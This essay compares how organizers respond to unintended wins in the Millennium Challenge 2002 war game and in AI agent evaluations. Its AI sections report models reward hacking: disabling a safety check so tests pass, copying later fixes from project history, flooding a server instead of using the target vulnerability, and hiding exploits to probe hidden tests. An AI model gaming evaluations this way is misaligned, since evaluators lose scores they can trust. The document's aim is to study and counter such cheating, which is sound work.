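# Changing the rules after an unexpected win in war games and AI evaluations

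## What a test measures, and what organizers can do after a surprise

Armed forces test plans in war games, and AI developers and outside evaluators test models on sets of tasks. In both, a participant sometimes wins in a way the organizers did not plan for. Early in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the force playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet in simulation, and the staff running the exercise restored the ships and carried on. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to fix a bug in a program. The project's stored history included the fix that human programmers had later made, and the agent found it and passed by copying it.

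Each of these is an unintended win, a success by a route the organizers did not plan for or did not want. A reclassification is a decision, made after the result, that such a win does not count as what the test was measuring. Whether a reclassification is sound depends on the result's validity, which is how well the result supports the conclusion people draw from it. Most of the disagreement over unintended wins arises because a result can be valid for one conclusion and useless for another.

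### How a military exercise works

In a war game, the players' decisions shape events, which then shape their next decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) treats this as the core of the technique. Blue plays the home force and Red plays the opposing force. Control, which can be one umpire or several hundred people, runs the game and rules on outcomes. Kass's *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008) describes a typical turn in which Blue gives its plan to a neutral cell, Red plans a countermove, and the neutral cell works out what happens, often using a simulation.

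That last step is adjudication. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data settle the outcome; in free adjudication, umpires use their professional judgment; and in semi-rigid adjudication, umpires start from the rules but can overrule them. The UK Ministry of Defence wants umpires to keep a light touch with every method, because control can otherwise become the "dominant player". It also warns that nudging results toward the average can hide how badly a plan suffers from bad luck.

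In free play, each side chooses its own actions and either can win. In a scripted exercise, the organizers decide some or all of the events beforehand. Many exercises fall between the two, especially when they involve real troops, who are available only on certain days and in certain places.

### How an AI agent evaluation works

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, Hamin and Edelman give debugging software and finding security holes as typical problems for an agent evaluation. The agent receives a written task and works in a test environment, which is a simulated or isolated computer system with the files and tools it needs. A scorer, usually a program, then decides whether the attempt succeeded.

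A scorer can reward something other than what the evaluator intended. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of real bugs from public software projects, and its scorer runs automated tests on the repaired code. The evaluator wants the bug repaired, but as CAISI points out, the scorer detects only whether the tests pass. In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini was given a bug that made a built-in safety check fail. The model disabled the safety check instead of fixing the bug, and its code passed the tests.

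This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or scorer instead of doing the task as intended. Many evaluators call it cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking in nearly the same way and counts recovering hidden answers as an example.

A program that applies fixed checks is what military war gamers call a rigid adjudicator. When evaluators read the record of a run afterwards and overrule the program, they are using semi-rigid adjudication, except that they do so after the game is over.

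An unexpected win often depends on an artifact, a feature of the test that has no counterpart in the situation the test stands for. For example, a benchmark built from old faults can accidentally let an agent look up the later fix, which a programmer working on a new fault could not do. In a military exercise, safety rules may confine an aircraft carrier to a small patch of sea, so Red has a fair idea where to look for it. What counts as an artifact depends on what the test stands for. If the test is meant to measure how well an agent uses everything available in a real codebase, access to the project's history belongs in it.

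### The purpose decides what a win means

The same event can serve as training, experiment, demonstration or measurement, and an unintended win means something different in each.

The purpose of training is practice, so if Red wins on the first morning and everybody goes home, the organizers have wasted the troops' time. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post sharply critical of the Red commander, relies heavily on this point. It argues that the sensible response to an early Red victory is to note the lesson, reset and continue, since an exercise is not a sports match, and that such resets are not uncommon.

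*The Practice of Military Experimentation* (McCue, 2003), based on McCue's four years at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, defines an experiment as an event that can turn out in several ways, a question with several possible answers, and a matching of outcomes to answers. The experimenters nearly always state that matching beforehand. In McCue's example, litmus paper turns red for an acid and blue for a base. An event with only one possible outcome is a demonstration. So if the organizers will not let the Red team win, a victory by the Blue team is no evidence that Blue's methods work.

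An unintended win in an experiment may answer a question nobody had asked, and that answer can be the experiment's best result. The laboratory's Urban Warrior experiments exposed basic flaws in the urban tactics Marines were learning, and McCue ranks this above the series' other findings. But a surprising result does not always lead to a finding. In another experiment, a late addition turned out differently from what almost everybody expected, and the analysts could not tell why or what to make of it.

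Most AI benchmarks are meant to measure participants on a common scale so that people can compare them. The comparison requires similar conditions for each participant. If one model exploits a loophole and another keeps to the spirit of the instructions, the second model is at a disadvantage in the scores because of its restraint. CAISI's *Background* raises this fairness problem alongside the problem of validity.

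Organizers often want several of these things at once. Millennium Challenge was officially an experiment, but it also involved live forces with a schedule to keep. Even a pure experiment has what Kass describes as a trade-off between requirements for validity. Tight control makes it easier to detect a change and isolate its cause, while free play makes it easier to relate the result to actual operations. No experiment can have both in full, so an organizer who restricts free play may improve the test in one respect but damage it in another.

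### Five responses to an unintended win

Organizers who decide not to let an unintended win simply stand have five main options.

1. Reset and continue. Control refloats a sunken fleet and play resumes. This saves the rest of the schedule and whatever the later phases can teach, and the early win survives as a finding if somebody writes it up. What the organizers lose is the aftermath: they never see how Blue would have managed without its ships. The loss grows if they weaken Red as well. According to an article on the defense website War on the Rocks, that happened each time control restored the fleet in Millennium Challenge, and a later Blue success is then poor evidence about the original opponent.

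2. Forbid the move. In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through one specified vulnerability. Some agents knocked the server offline with a crude flood of data instead, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new rule that followed: an agent that causes the effect without using the vulnerability fails. The task survives and every later participant faces the same explicit terms. Evaluators no longer learn what an agent would do without the rule. They can also forbid too much. An earlier CVE-Bench instruction had barred agents from looking up any additional information, although human researchers would often download the source code to inspect it, and CAISI relaxed it.

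3. Rescore the result. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier AI models, marks detected cheating attempts as failures under its standard method. Every run stays in the count and the exploit earns nothing. But the score now treats an agent that could not do the task and an agent that never tried to do it the intended way as the same.

4. Discard the run. METR also calculated a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the cheating attempts left out. Discarding avoids a verdict on ability that the run cannot support, but the holes it leaves need not be random. Here it left no data at all for several informative long tasks, and the model's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time) ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the attempts.

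5. Repair the test and run it again. After the agent copied the later repair, Luo and colleagues removed that repair from the history the agent could reach, replayed the old commands to confirm that they now found nothing, and made fresh attempts. Of the five responses this gives the most direct evidence about the ability the test was for. It costs more, and the repaired test is a different test, so old and new scores are not strictly comparable. A repair can also miss. On another task the first patch left a readable copy of the protected material elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it.

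Resetting, forbidding and repairing change the conditions of what comes next but leave the record of the finished run as it was. An organizer who repairs the test therefore still has to decide whether to let the earlier win stand, rescore it or discard it.

### Three claims about the winner

An unintended win can bear on three claims about the winner. The first is that it has the target ability, which is what the organizers built the test to measure. The win may also be evidence that it has route-finding ability, the ability to discover and use an unplanned way to succeed. The third claim is about disposition, which is what a system tends to do unasked rather than what it is able to do. The win may be evidence that the winner will take unplanned routes without anyone telling it to.

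The agent that copied the repair listed the past changes to one file, including changes from after the fault, found one whose title matched the problem, and displayed it in full. Both an agent that could barely program and an excellent one could have copied the answer from there, so the pass doesn't help an evaluator tell them apart and is worthless as evidence of the target ability.

A pass obtained through a shortcut doesn't show whether a model has the ability being tested or lacks it. After Luo and colleagues closed the shortcut in one task, new runs repaired the same fault legitimately. In another task, three models had passed by downloading a ready-made description of an industrial robot from the internet. With network access blocked, only one of nine new attempts passed. The original scores could not have distinguished these two cases.

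The pattern holds on a larger scale. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. The model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Yet when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, which suggests that the model could have solved many of the looked-up tasks on its own.

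The copied repair is strong evidence of route-finding ability, because the agent found an unplanned route and used it. But this route took little skill, since searching a file's history needs only a couple of ordinary commands. METR saw a much more inventive example when GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. One success also doesn't show that an agent can find such routes reliably. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. That account also explains why the target ability stayed unknown in the copying case, since the agent had not tried to work out a repair.

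Measuring disposition takes more than one run, because it means finding out how often a system does something and under what instructions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it tested attempted to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. More capable models did not attempt it at a consistently higher or lower rate, which is a good reason to treat disposition and ability separately. Failed attempts are also evidence of disposition. In hacking puzzles where the agent must recover a secret string, CAISI found that every model tried to guess the string on at least one task, and none of the guesses worked. The wording of the task matters as well. Jain saw more hacking attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

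Evaluators disagree about whether an agent must know it is breaking the rules for its win to count as cheating. CAISI's definition leaves out the model's understanding, because the score misleads readers whether or not the agent knew it was breaking a rule. Luo and colleagues call a pass "unearned" whenever the agent has not solved the task, but they generally require evidence of a deliberate choice before labeling it a violation. Both approaches seem right for their own purposes, since intent doesn't affect whether a pass demonstrates the target ability but matters a great deal to what evaluators can infer from the pass about the agent's disposition.

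Organizers can also change what a test measures, so that it records the act they would otherwise want to prevent. Reading a hidden answer spoils an ordinary coding test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately leaves solutions and tests in a folder the agent can open, and monitors whether it opens them.

The three claims apply differently in war games. Red has orders to behave like an enemy, so a ruthless or unexpected attack reveals little about what its commander would do unasked. The organizers are also usually testing Blue's plans, whereas an AI evaluation tests the winner. If Red sinks Blue's fleet, that is evidence of Red's skill at finding a way to win, but the organizers care most about whether Blue's way of fighting can survive an opponent who attacks that way.

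## The sinking of the fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had ordered it, and US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for getting the armed services to operate together, spent more than two years preparing it. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. It cost $250 million, according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), a War on the Rocks article that draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

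The command wanted to test a way of fighting called Rapid Decisive Operations. At a press briefing on 17 September 2002, Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, traced the idea to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted operations that took months to take weeks. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), is the fullest public statement of the organizers' side. The speed was supposed to come from knowing more than the enemy. One concept being tested, operational net assessment, combined material from separate intelligence agencies and arranged it as causes and effects, so that a commander could see how pressure on one part of an enemy state would affect the rest.

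Congress wanted live forces as well as simulation. Real troops, ships and aircraft operated at nine sites, and the rest of the war took place on computers. For the simulation, the organizers linked 42 models that the services had built for their own purposes. The positions of forces had to match in the live and simulated parts, which later caused trouble.

*Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), an analysis of the Navy's part in the exercise, describes a scenario set in 2007. Country Red lies beside a strait that matters to the world economy, and a faction inside Red has seized islands from a neighbor, interrupted oil shipments and threatened nearby states with weapons of mass destruction. Training ranges in the American Southwest represented Red's mainland, the sea off southern California represented the strait, and Santa Catalina represented one of the captured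 islands. *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002) identified the setting as Iran, under a regime that behaved more like Iraq's.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the commander of the faction, a general whom Red's weak government could not control. He had about 90 people, while Lieutenant General B. B. Bell of the Army led Blue's 350. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* reported that Bell's staff had only two weeks to prepare because the corps that should have led Blue was in Afghanistan. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally picked Van Riper and thought him a "devious sort of guy".

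Van Riper had reason to want guarantees. According to Zenko, during the command's exercise the year before, control told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. Control had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported the exercise to Congress as a success for its concepts. When Van Riper complained about this, he was promised "a free play and honest exercise" in 2002. Just before Millennium Challenge, Kernan said publicly that the exercise was free play and that Red had "the ability to win here".

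Kernan later said he regretted the words "free play", and he argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. According to DVIDS, Kernan had already called the event an experiment, in which some things would fail, before it began. But the distinction does little to weaken the promise of free play, because an experiment, as McCue defines it, must also be able to turn out more than one way.

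### The strike of 27 July

Blue's ships were already inside the Gulf when play began. Van Riper had wanted to lay mines and fire missiles from merchant ships while Blue's fleet was arriving, but the exercise's controllers refused because Blue could not have adjusted its effects tasking order, which set out its forces' tasks, before play began. Van Riper gives this account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report he wrote for the command on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon declassified part of the report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it.

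On 25 July Blue sent Red an ultimatum with eight demands, the last of which was surrender. The deadline was 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July, and Van Riper took that to be the hour at which Blue meant to attack. He had other grounds for expecting war:

- The US government had publicly adopted a policy of striking threats pre-emptively.
- He had tried twice to open talks with Blue and had failed.
- A second group of amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their landing craft, came through the strait early on 27 July.

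On 26 July he held a rehearsal in which about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use took off and stayed over land. Blue did not react. His forces used the radio as little as they could. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers signaled to aircraft with flashing lights. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, code words went out with the morning call to prayer.

Red attacked on 27 July, the fourth day of the exercise. Missiles came from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low in radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide runs. In Zenko's account, the volume of fire quickly overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks incoming missiles and directs the ships' defenses against them. Van Riper estimated that the whole battle lasted five or perhaps ten minutes. The speedboats, the most famous part of the story,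 may have mattered little. Van Riper's own report lists small boats among the Red assets that had "minimal effects" in the exercise, which would mean the missiles did nearly all the damage.

Sources differ on how many ships Blue lost. Zenko gives 19, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Jones's Washington Post article on the release of Van Riper's report, also gives 19. Wikipedia's article gives 16. The difference may partly come from whether people counted ships that were out of action but had not sunk. Nobody seriously disputes the scale of the loss. Gallup and colleagues record hits on both the carrier's battle group and an amphibious group. Bell admitted that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy", and Robert Oakley, a former ambassador who played Red's head of state, said that Red "sank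 a lot of the fleet".

### Why control restored the ships

Gary Luck, the retired Army general who led control, phoned Kernan and told him that Van Riper had "slimed all of the ships". Van Riper wanted to keep attacking, but the exercise was supposed to include a forced landing by live troops, who were waiting at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, off the coast of San Diego and at Fort Irwin in the California desert. Kernan had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the services needed them for real operations after the attacks of September 2001. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko, and he ordered control to refloat the fleet. The land assault went ahead on 30 July, three days after the strike.

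General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made a broader argument, which the blog post *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* quotes from the Guardian. If Red killed him on the first day, he could sit idle for the other 13, or the organizers could revive him and get "13 more days' worth of experiment" out of him. Almost three weeks actually remained after the strike, which makes his argument stronger. Zenko, who is otherwise hard on the command, defended the refloating to Jones on similar grounds, saying that the command had a very large game to run and would put the ships back if it needed them. About a fifth of the participants were in live exercises, which could not realistically have continued without a fleet.

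These are good reasons for restoring the ships, but they have no bearing on whether the attack would have worked, because they would have been equally good if the simulator had been perfect and the attack completely realistic. According to Jones, however, an adjudicator also ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare. A shortage of transport aircraft is not evidence for that ruling.

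Control's count of the losses confused the result of the battle with what the exercise needed in order to continue. In Van Riper's account, control ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He calls this number "re-engineered" because control had worked backward from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. An organizer has to work out a number like this before restarting play, but if it is recorded as the result of the battle, later readers will conclude that Blue's defenses mostly held. Control could have kept the schedule just as well by recording that Red sank the fleet and that play resumed with most of it restored.

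Kernan did not defend the lower figure in public. When a reporter at the September briefing said that Blue's fleet had been sunk, he answered, "True, it was," and explained why he thought it had happened.

### The faults in the simulator

Kernan attributed the loss mainly to the ships' position. Real amphibious ships were taking part, and off a busy coast they could train only in fixed lanes clear of commercial traffic. When they entered those lanes, the simulation moved its own ships to match. This put the fleet in plain view of Red's shore, when it would normally have stayed over the horizon, far enough out to defend itself. Kernan said the organizers hadn't thought about this until it happened, adding, "And that's about the time he attacked." The Navy complained to him that it never fights that way.

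He also said that the Navy's model of the ships' defenses assumed a conventional war on the open sea. In a Gulf full of airliners and merchant ships, the simulated fleet began to shoot at civilians, so the organizers switched that part of the model off.

If both explanations are right and complete, Red fired at ships that were too close to shore and could not protect themselves, and its victory was largely an artifact of how the exercise was run. But two of Kernan's remarks give reason to doubt the explanations. When a reporter asked whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, he said he had not yet been able to assess what happened, although seven weeks had passed. He also said at one point that the organizers had shut off "some of" the self-defense systems, so it is unclear how much protection the ships still had.

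The training lanes were only part of the reason the fleet was close to land. The Navy was there to practice opening a strait against submarines, mines, coastal cruise missiles and swarms of small boats, in what Gallup and colleagues call a "difficult littoral environment", meaning one close to shore. A reporter asked Cash whether the exercise wasn't supposed to test that kind of fighting. Cash didn't think so, and mentioned modeling anomalies, but said one could still ask why Blue's staff had failed to anticipate the attack. Both had a point, because a fleet opening a strait must come close to land at some stage, but its commander would choose when and would presumably deal with the coastal missiles first.

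Naval Gazing, the skeptical blog post from 2018, treated the two faults Kernan described as one of three possible explanations for the sinking. Its author argued that if they were the cause, Van Riper had no claim to a victory and not resetting would have been absurd. But he admitted that he could not establish which explanation was true. He also noted that the command's 752-page official report does not mention these faults as the reason for the loss, which counts against this explanation.

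Naval Gazing also gives an explanation that doesn't involve a computer fault. Any large exercise has artificial starting conditions, and Van Riper could have exploited them because he knew roughly where the ships had to be and when. Kernan lent this some support when he said of the landings that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". Van Riper wrote that the organizers had removed his computer's connections to Blue's data and to control, and that his simulation workstations filtered out Blue's true positions. Both statements can be true, since an experienced general could guess the timetable of a landing exercise without access to Blue's computers.

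The third account comes from the naval analyst Stuart Slade, who claims that Van Riper cheated by inventing forces, and that small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The blog's author thought this plausible but slightly less likely than the other accounts. Evidence he did not have in 2018 makes it look weaker. Van Riper's report describes a demanding process in which his team had to document, before the exercise, every capability it wanted. His aircraft flew a rehearsal the day before the attack, and Cash said that the organizers could see the strike coming. It is hard to see how Van Riper could have invented forces that the organizers had watched prepare. The objection about the boats also does not fit Zenko's description of the attack, in which the speedboats carried explosives and the missiles came from elsewhere.

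In the blog's comments, the author repeated a claim that the simulation delivered messages from Red's motorcycle couriers instantly, as if by radio. He said he did not know whether this was true and saw no good way to find out. If it was, Red had the secrecy of couriers without the delay. A plan that Red had fixed and rehearsed beforehand would have gained less from this than an improvised one.

The author later judged Van Riper less harshly. After a reader's comment, he added that Van Riper seemed sincerely worried about the Navy's weakness near shore and may have believed the organizers had promised him more freedom than the simulation could support.

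### The naval expert's rescoring

Van Riper's report includes an attempt, absent from all the earlier accounts, to score the battle again with a fault removed. A retired naval officer judged, ship by ship, which vessels Red's missiles had destroyed or put out of action. The officer had 30 years in surface warfare and had commanded the Pacific training group that teaches crews damage control and firefighting. The officer counted far more losses than control did, and control entered several of the ships the officer judged lost as "fully operational".

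Somebody then examined the linked models and found that Blue's defensive missiles could not shoot down enemy missiles launched from aircraft, a fault nobody had recognized before. This had plainly helped Red, so the officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile from the list and judged the ships again. The count fell by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

A simplified calculation shows why the change was so small. Suppose a ship takes *a* hits from air-launched missiles and *s* hits from everything else, and *k* hits are enough to put it out of the fight. (In reality, the damage also depends on the warhead and where it strikes.) The original scoring counts the ship as lost if *a* + *s* is at least *k*. The corrected scoring counts it as lost only if *s* alone is at least *k*. The result therefore changes only for a ship that needed the air-launched hits to reach *k*, and *Antietam*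 was the only one.

The correction is generous to Blue. It assumes that working defenses would have stopped every air-launched missile, when some would surely have got through. It also ignores the interceptors that ships would have used up in stopping them, which would no longer have been available against other missiles. Timing is the only factor it omits that would favor Blue. If the air-launched missiles hit first and knocked out a ship's defenses, removing them should also have let that ship stop some of the later missiles. This is unlikely to have saved many ships, because the attack lasted minutes and Red had timed its weapons to arrive together. The fault therefore helped Red but does not explain the loss of the fleet.

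The officer removed only the hits that the fault had made possible and kept the rest of the battle. This method would be useful to anyone who has detailed records and suspects a fault. METR, by contrast, discarded whole attempts when it calculated a result for GPT-5.6 Sol that excluded cheating.

But the rescoring corrected for only one of the faults that Kernan described. The others matter more after that correction, because the remaining losses came from weapons that Red launched from land or sea, and a fleet over the horizon with its defenses switched on would have had its best chance against these. We can't tell from this exercise how many more ships would have been restored if the officer had been able to correct for position and defenses too.

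The accounts of the defenses are also hard to reconcile. If the organizers had switched off all of the ships' defenses, there would be little reason to single out air-launched missiles as the ones Blue could not stop. Zenko's description of an overwhelmed Aegis also suggests that the system was working but overloaded. Kernan and Van Riper may have been describing the same problem from different perspectives, or the organizers may have switched off only certain close-range defenses. If the ships could intercept surface-launched missiles, most of the expert's corrected count deserves to be taken seriously, but if they couldn't, the count mainly shows what happens to undefended ships.

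The simulation also had faults that favored Blue. Van Riper complains that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors of one advanced type than the United States would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. He concludes that nobody should draw any lesson from Blue's success against ballistic missiles. Gallup and colleagues add that the people operating simulated ships had to fight them as though in real combat, so a ship could be lost because its operator handled it badly, even if Blue's plans and organization were good. They do not say whether this happened on 27 July.

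| Condition in the simulation | Source | Side it favored | Did the expert correct for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue could not intercept air-launched missiles | Van Riper | Red | Yes; one ship fewer lost |
| Live ships' lanes put the fleet close to shore | Kernan | Red | No |
| Organizers switched off some ship defenses | Kernan | Red | No |
| Operators sometimes handled ships badly | Gallup and colleagues | Red | No |
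| Blue had more interceptors than would exist in 2007 | Van Riper | Blue | No |

The obvious way to settle the matter was to rerun the attack, preferably many times, with the ships back over the horizon and the defenses repaired. Kernan told the briefing that he would like to do most concept experiments in simulation, where the organizers can stop, change something and start over without wasting troops' time. But Gallup and colleagues write that in Millennium Challenge the Navy's analysts could not repeat events under changed conditions, and lacked the access to the simulation they needed to understand how it had produced its results. An outsider who wanted to check the expert's work would have had the same problem.

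All of this evidence comes through Van Riper, who was not a neutral witness. He had commanded the winning side, had distrusted the command since the previous year, and was writing to show that it had spoiled the exercise. Control placed more and more limits on Red after the refloating, and by 12 August he was furious about them. He doesn't name the naval officer or explain how he or she came to do the scoring. But if he had only wanted to exaggerate his victory, he could have left out the interception fault and the ship he lost because of it. He also submitted the report to the command's senior officers, who had the records and could have contradicted him. For these last two reasons, the rescoring deserves some weight, though less than a published analysis by somebody with no stake in the answer.

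### The warning that Blue's staff missed

At the briefing, Cash also gave an explanation for the loss that was unrelated to the ship models. Operational net assessment was supposed to warn Blue of such an attack, and he said bluntly that it had failed. The organizers, who could see both sides, knew that Red was about to strike and watched to see whether Blue would notice. Bell had sensed what was coming, apparently from long conversations with other commanders over the new communications network, but his staff had "absolutely no idea".

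The blog post on the command's perspective treats the missed warning as another anomaly of the simulation and says the naval staff missed it. Cash spoke only of "the staff", and he presented the episode as a lesson from the experiment about one of its main concepts. He blamed both the immature technology used to combine intelligence and the staff's continued use of old planning methods.

Van Riper's report supports him on the central point. It quotes a summary from Blue's assessment, dated 15 July, that described Red's aircraft practicing over water, apparently so that missiles launched from the air and the surface would reach a valuable American ship at nearly the same moment. The attack twelve days later largely matched that description. Blue did not issue a warning based on this information, and it then ignored the rehearsal on 26 July.

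This finding doesn't depend on the disputed ship count. The staff would have been just as surprised if the fleet had been over the horizon with every defense working, although the surprise would have done less damage. The finding is also the only part of the exercise on which the organizers and their angriest critic agree. It also had some effect on the command's conclusions. Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that the tools for operational net assessment were "not there yet". The official report was milder about the battle itself and, according to Jones, rated the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

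## The scripted second phase of Millennium Challenge 2002

Van Riper expected the exercise to continue after he sank the fleet. He had played in many joint war games, and according to a trade-press report quoted by the security website OODA Loop, his team prepared for another round because he knew control would reset the game. He objected to how control treated Red over the next two weeks and how the command then used Blue's victory.

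### How control limited Red

Even before the strike, Red could not begin any significant offensive between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because control lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock. Control rewrote these night rules on 28 July, the day after the strike, and again before dawn on 29 July. The first revision kept Red's ships where they were and banned submarine attacks. The second let both sides move, but on land Blue could start a fight and Red could only defend itself. Jones describes this restriction on land combat as a general one after the restart, but in Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* it applies only at night.

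Control also protected Blue's airlift. On 27 July, Red wanted terrorists to shoot down a civilian airliner under contract to the military. Control refused because real operations had left the computer processing Blue's deployment schedule short of memory, and nobody could stop or change the run. The next day, Control also refused a request to shoot down a tanker aircraft.

The biggest change came on 29 July. Live troops were about to land, but control judged that Blue had "not set conditions for conducting forcible entry operations", meaning too much of Red's defense was still working. Brigadier General Jim Smith, the exercise director, began giving orders directly to Red's chief of staff, George Utter, a retired Army colonel who normally worked for Smith. Van Riper told the Army Times in August 2002 that he had issued his own guidance that morning, then found Utter giving the staff different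 instructions. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) quotes the story. Van Riper said he stepped down as Red's commander to spare Utter a moral dilemma, and stayed on as an adviser. A commenter on that page claims that control threw him out for arguing over every rule, but gave no evidence when the blog's editor asked for it.

Van Riper's report reproduces the messages from 29 July in which control cleared the way for the landing. Control ordered Red's surviving missile batteries to switch on their radars, which gave away their positions, and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If that did not work within 13 hours, control would turn the batteries off over the next two hours. In one message, control applied the same treatment to Red's coastal missiles and added that this "may be overkill". In another, it noted that a battery close to the paratroopers' route was still active and would probably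 have to be turned off. Red also had orders not to fire on the aircraft bringing in the troops.

On the same day, Van Riper said he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. Smith refused because this did not fit the personality of the general Van Riper was playing. Van Riper replied in his report that the people who wrote the role had clearly made the general willing to use chemical weapons in exactly those circumstances. On 1 August Utter, by then acting as Red's commander, asked again. This time control objected that the exercise was classified only as secret, and that Blue's response would involve more tightly restricted information. Two days later, Blue's senior mentor took over deciding where Red's chemical weapons were.

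Kernan gave reporters a different reason in September. He said a persistent chemical on the landing area would have made Blue wait, and the 36-hour limit on the transport aircraft left no time for that. This is a much better reason than either of the two Red heard at the time. It also implies that the weapons would have worked as Van Riper intended, by delaying Blue.

By 5 August Blue was planning to attack four disputed islands and could not assemble enough force to beat the defenders. Control told Red to write the surrender of two islands into the script, so that Blue had to attack only the others. Van Riper offers three possible explanations for Blue's difficulty:

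- The designers had made Red too strong from the outset.
- Operational net assessment, the intelligence concept that had already missed the strike on the fleet, had not told Blue where to concentrate its power.
- The simulation had left Red with more troops than it should have had.

Two of these explanations are faults in the test, and the other is evidence against one of the main concepts. The organizers could have investigated which was true, but the surrender let Blue continue without finding out.

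Blue was also hunting the general Van Riper had played. Red placed him in the simulation from 1 August, and Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August, scriptwriters supplied his location every day, until a special operations raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

### Van Riper's ratings

After each complaint, Van Riper rated in brackets how much the constraint would affect an assessment of the concepts under test. The possible ratings were minimal, minor, moderate, significant and very significant. He chose "assess" as the criterion because three of the six official documents he consulted used the word. The ratings therefore measure damage to the experiment, so a rule could be very unfair to Red and still get a low rating.

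| Constraint | Van Riper's rating of its effect |
|---|---|
| No major Red offensives at night | Significant |
| Night rules rewritten on 28 and 29 July | Minimal |
| Attacks on Blue's airlift refused | Moderate to significant |
| Exercise director took over Red's decisions | Very significant |
| Chemical weapons refused | Significant |
| Surrender of two islands | Moderate |
| Red general's location scripted | Very significant |

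He calls these evaluations subjective, and he does not define the levels. He saw Blue's actions only from Red's side, so he left out the dozens of technical and procedural initiatives that the services were trying at the same time. He called the effect of the rewritten night rules minimal, even though they distracted his staff for two days. He rated the effect of the island surrender on its own as moderate, but that of the scripting as a whole as very significant. This difference seems right, because analysts can set aside one staged event and learn from the rest, but they have little left to learn from once control is making most of the enemy's decisions.

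His best example of an unusable result is Blue's defense against ballistic missiles, with its 67 surplus interceptors. This has nothing to do with the script. The Navy expected the first 50 of a suitable interceptor in 2008, a year after the scenario's date. Blue fired 68 and then another 49 in the exercise. Van Riper's figure allows for the first batch arriving a year early:

68 + 49 − 50 = 67

Without that allowance, none of the 117 interceptors would have existed.

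Kernan had used the same kind of argument against Red when he said the simulation put Blue's ships too close to shore. Anyone who discounts Red's victory for that reason has to discount Blue's missile defense as well. But a fault that helps the winner weakens a result, while one that helps the loser usually doesn't. If Red's missiles had got through, the extra interceptors would have made the result more convincing, since a defense that fails with 117 interceptors would hardly do better with 50.

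### What a scripted event can test

Kernan told reporters, "We did not preconceive anything." He explained in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* that an exercise uses current doctrine and equipment and measures troops against known standards. An experiment, he said, tests a hypothesis about future operations, and its organizers have to create the conditions they want to observe. In both, the enemy can think freely but cannot do whatever it likes, because time, troops and training areas are limited, so he regretted having promised "free play". He also granted that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from Red's point of view.

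Cash added that even at the Army's National Training Center, where visiting units fight a resident enemy force, the enemy commander's job is to set conditions for the visitors. He thought a separate "red team" of critics should attack a concept, starting as soon as somebody begins writing it down. "I want the concept to fail," he said. But Van Riper told the Army Times that he hadn't seen the command kill off a single idea.

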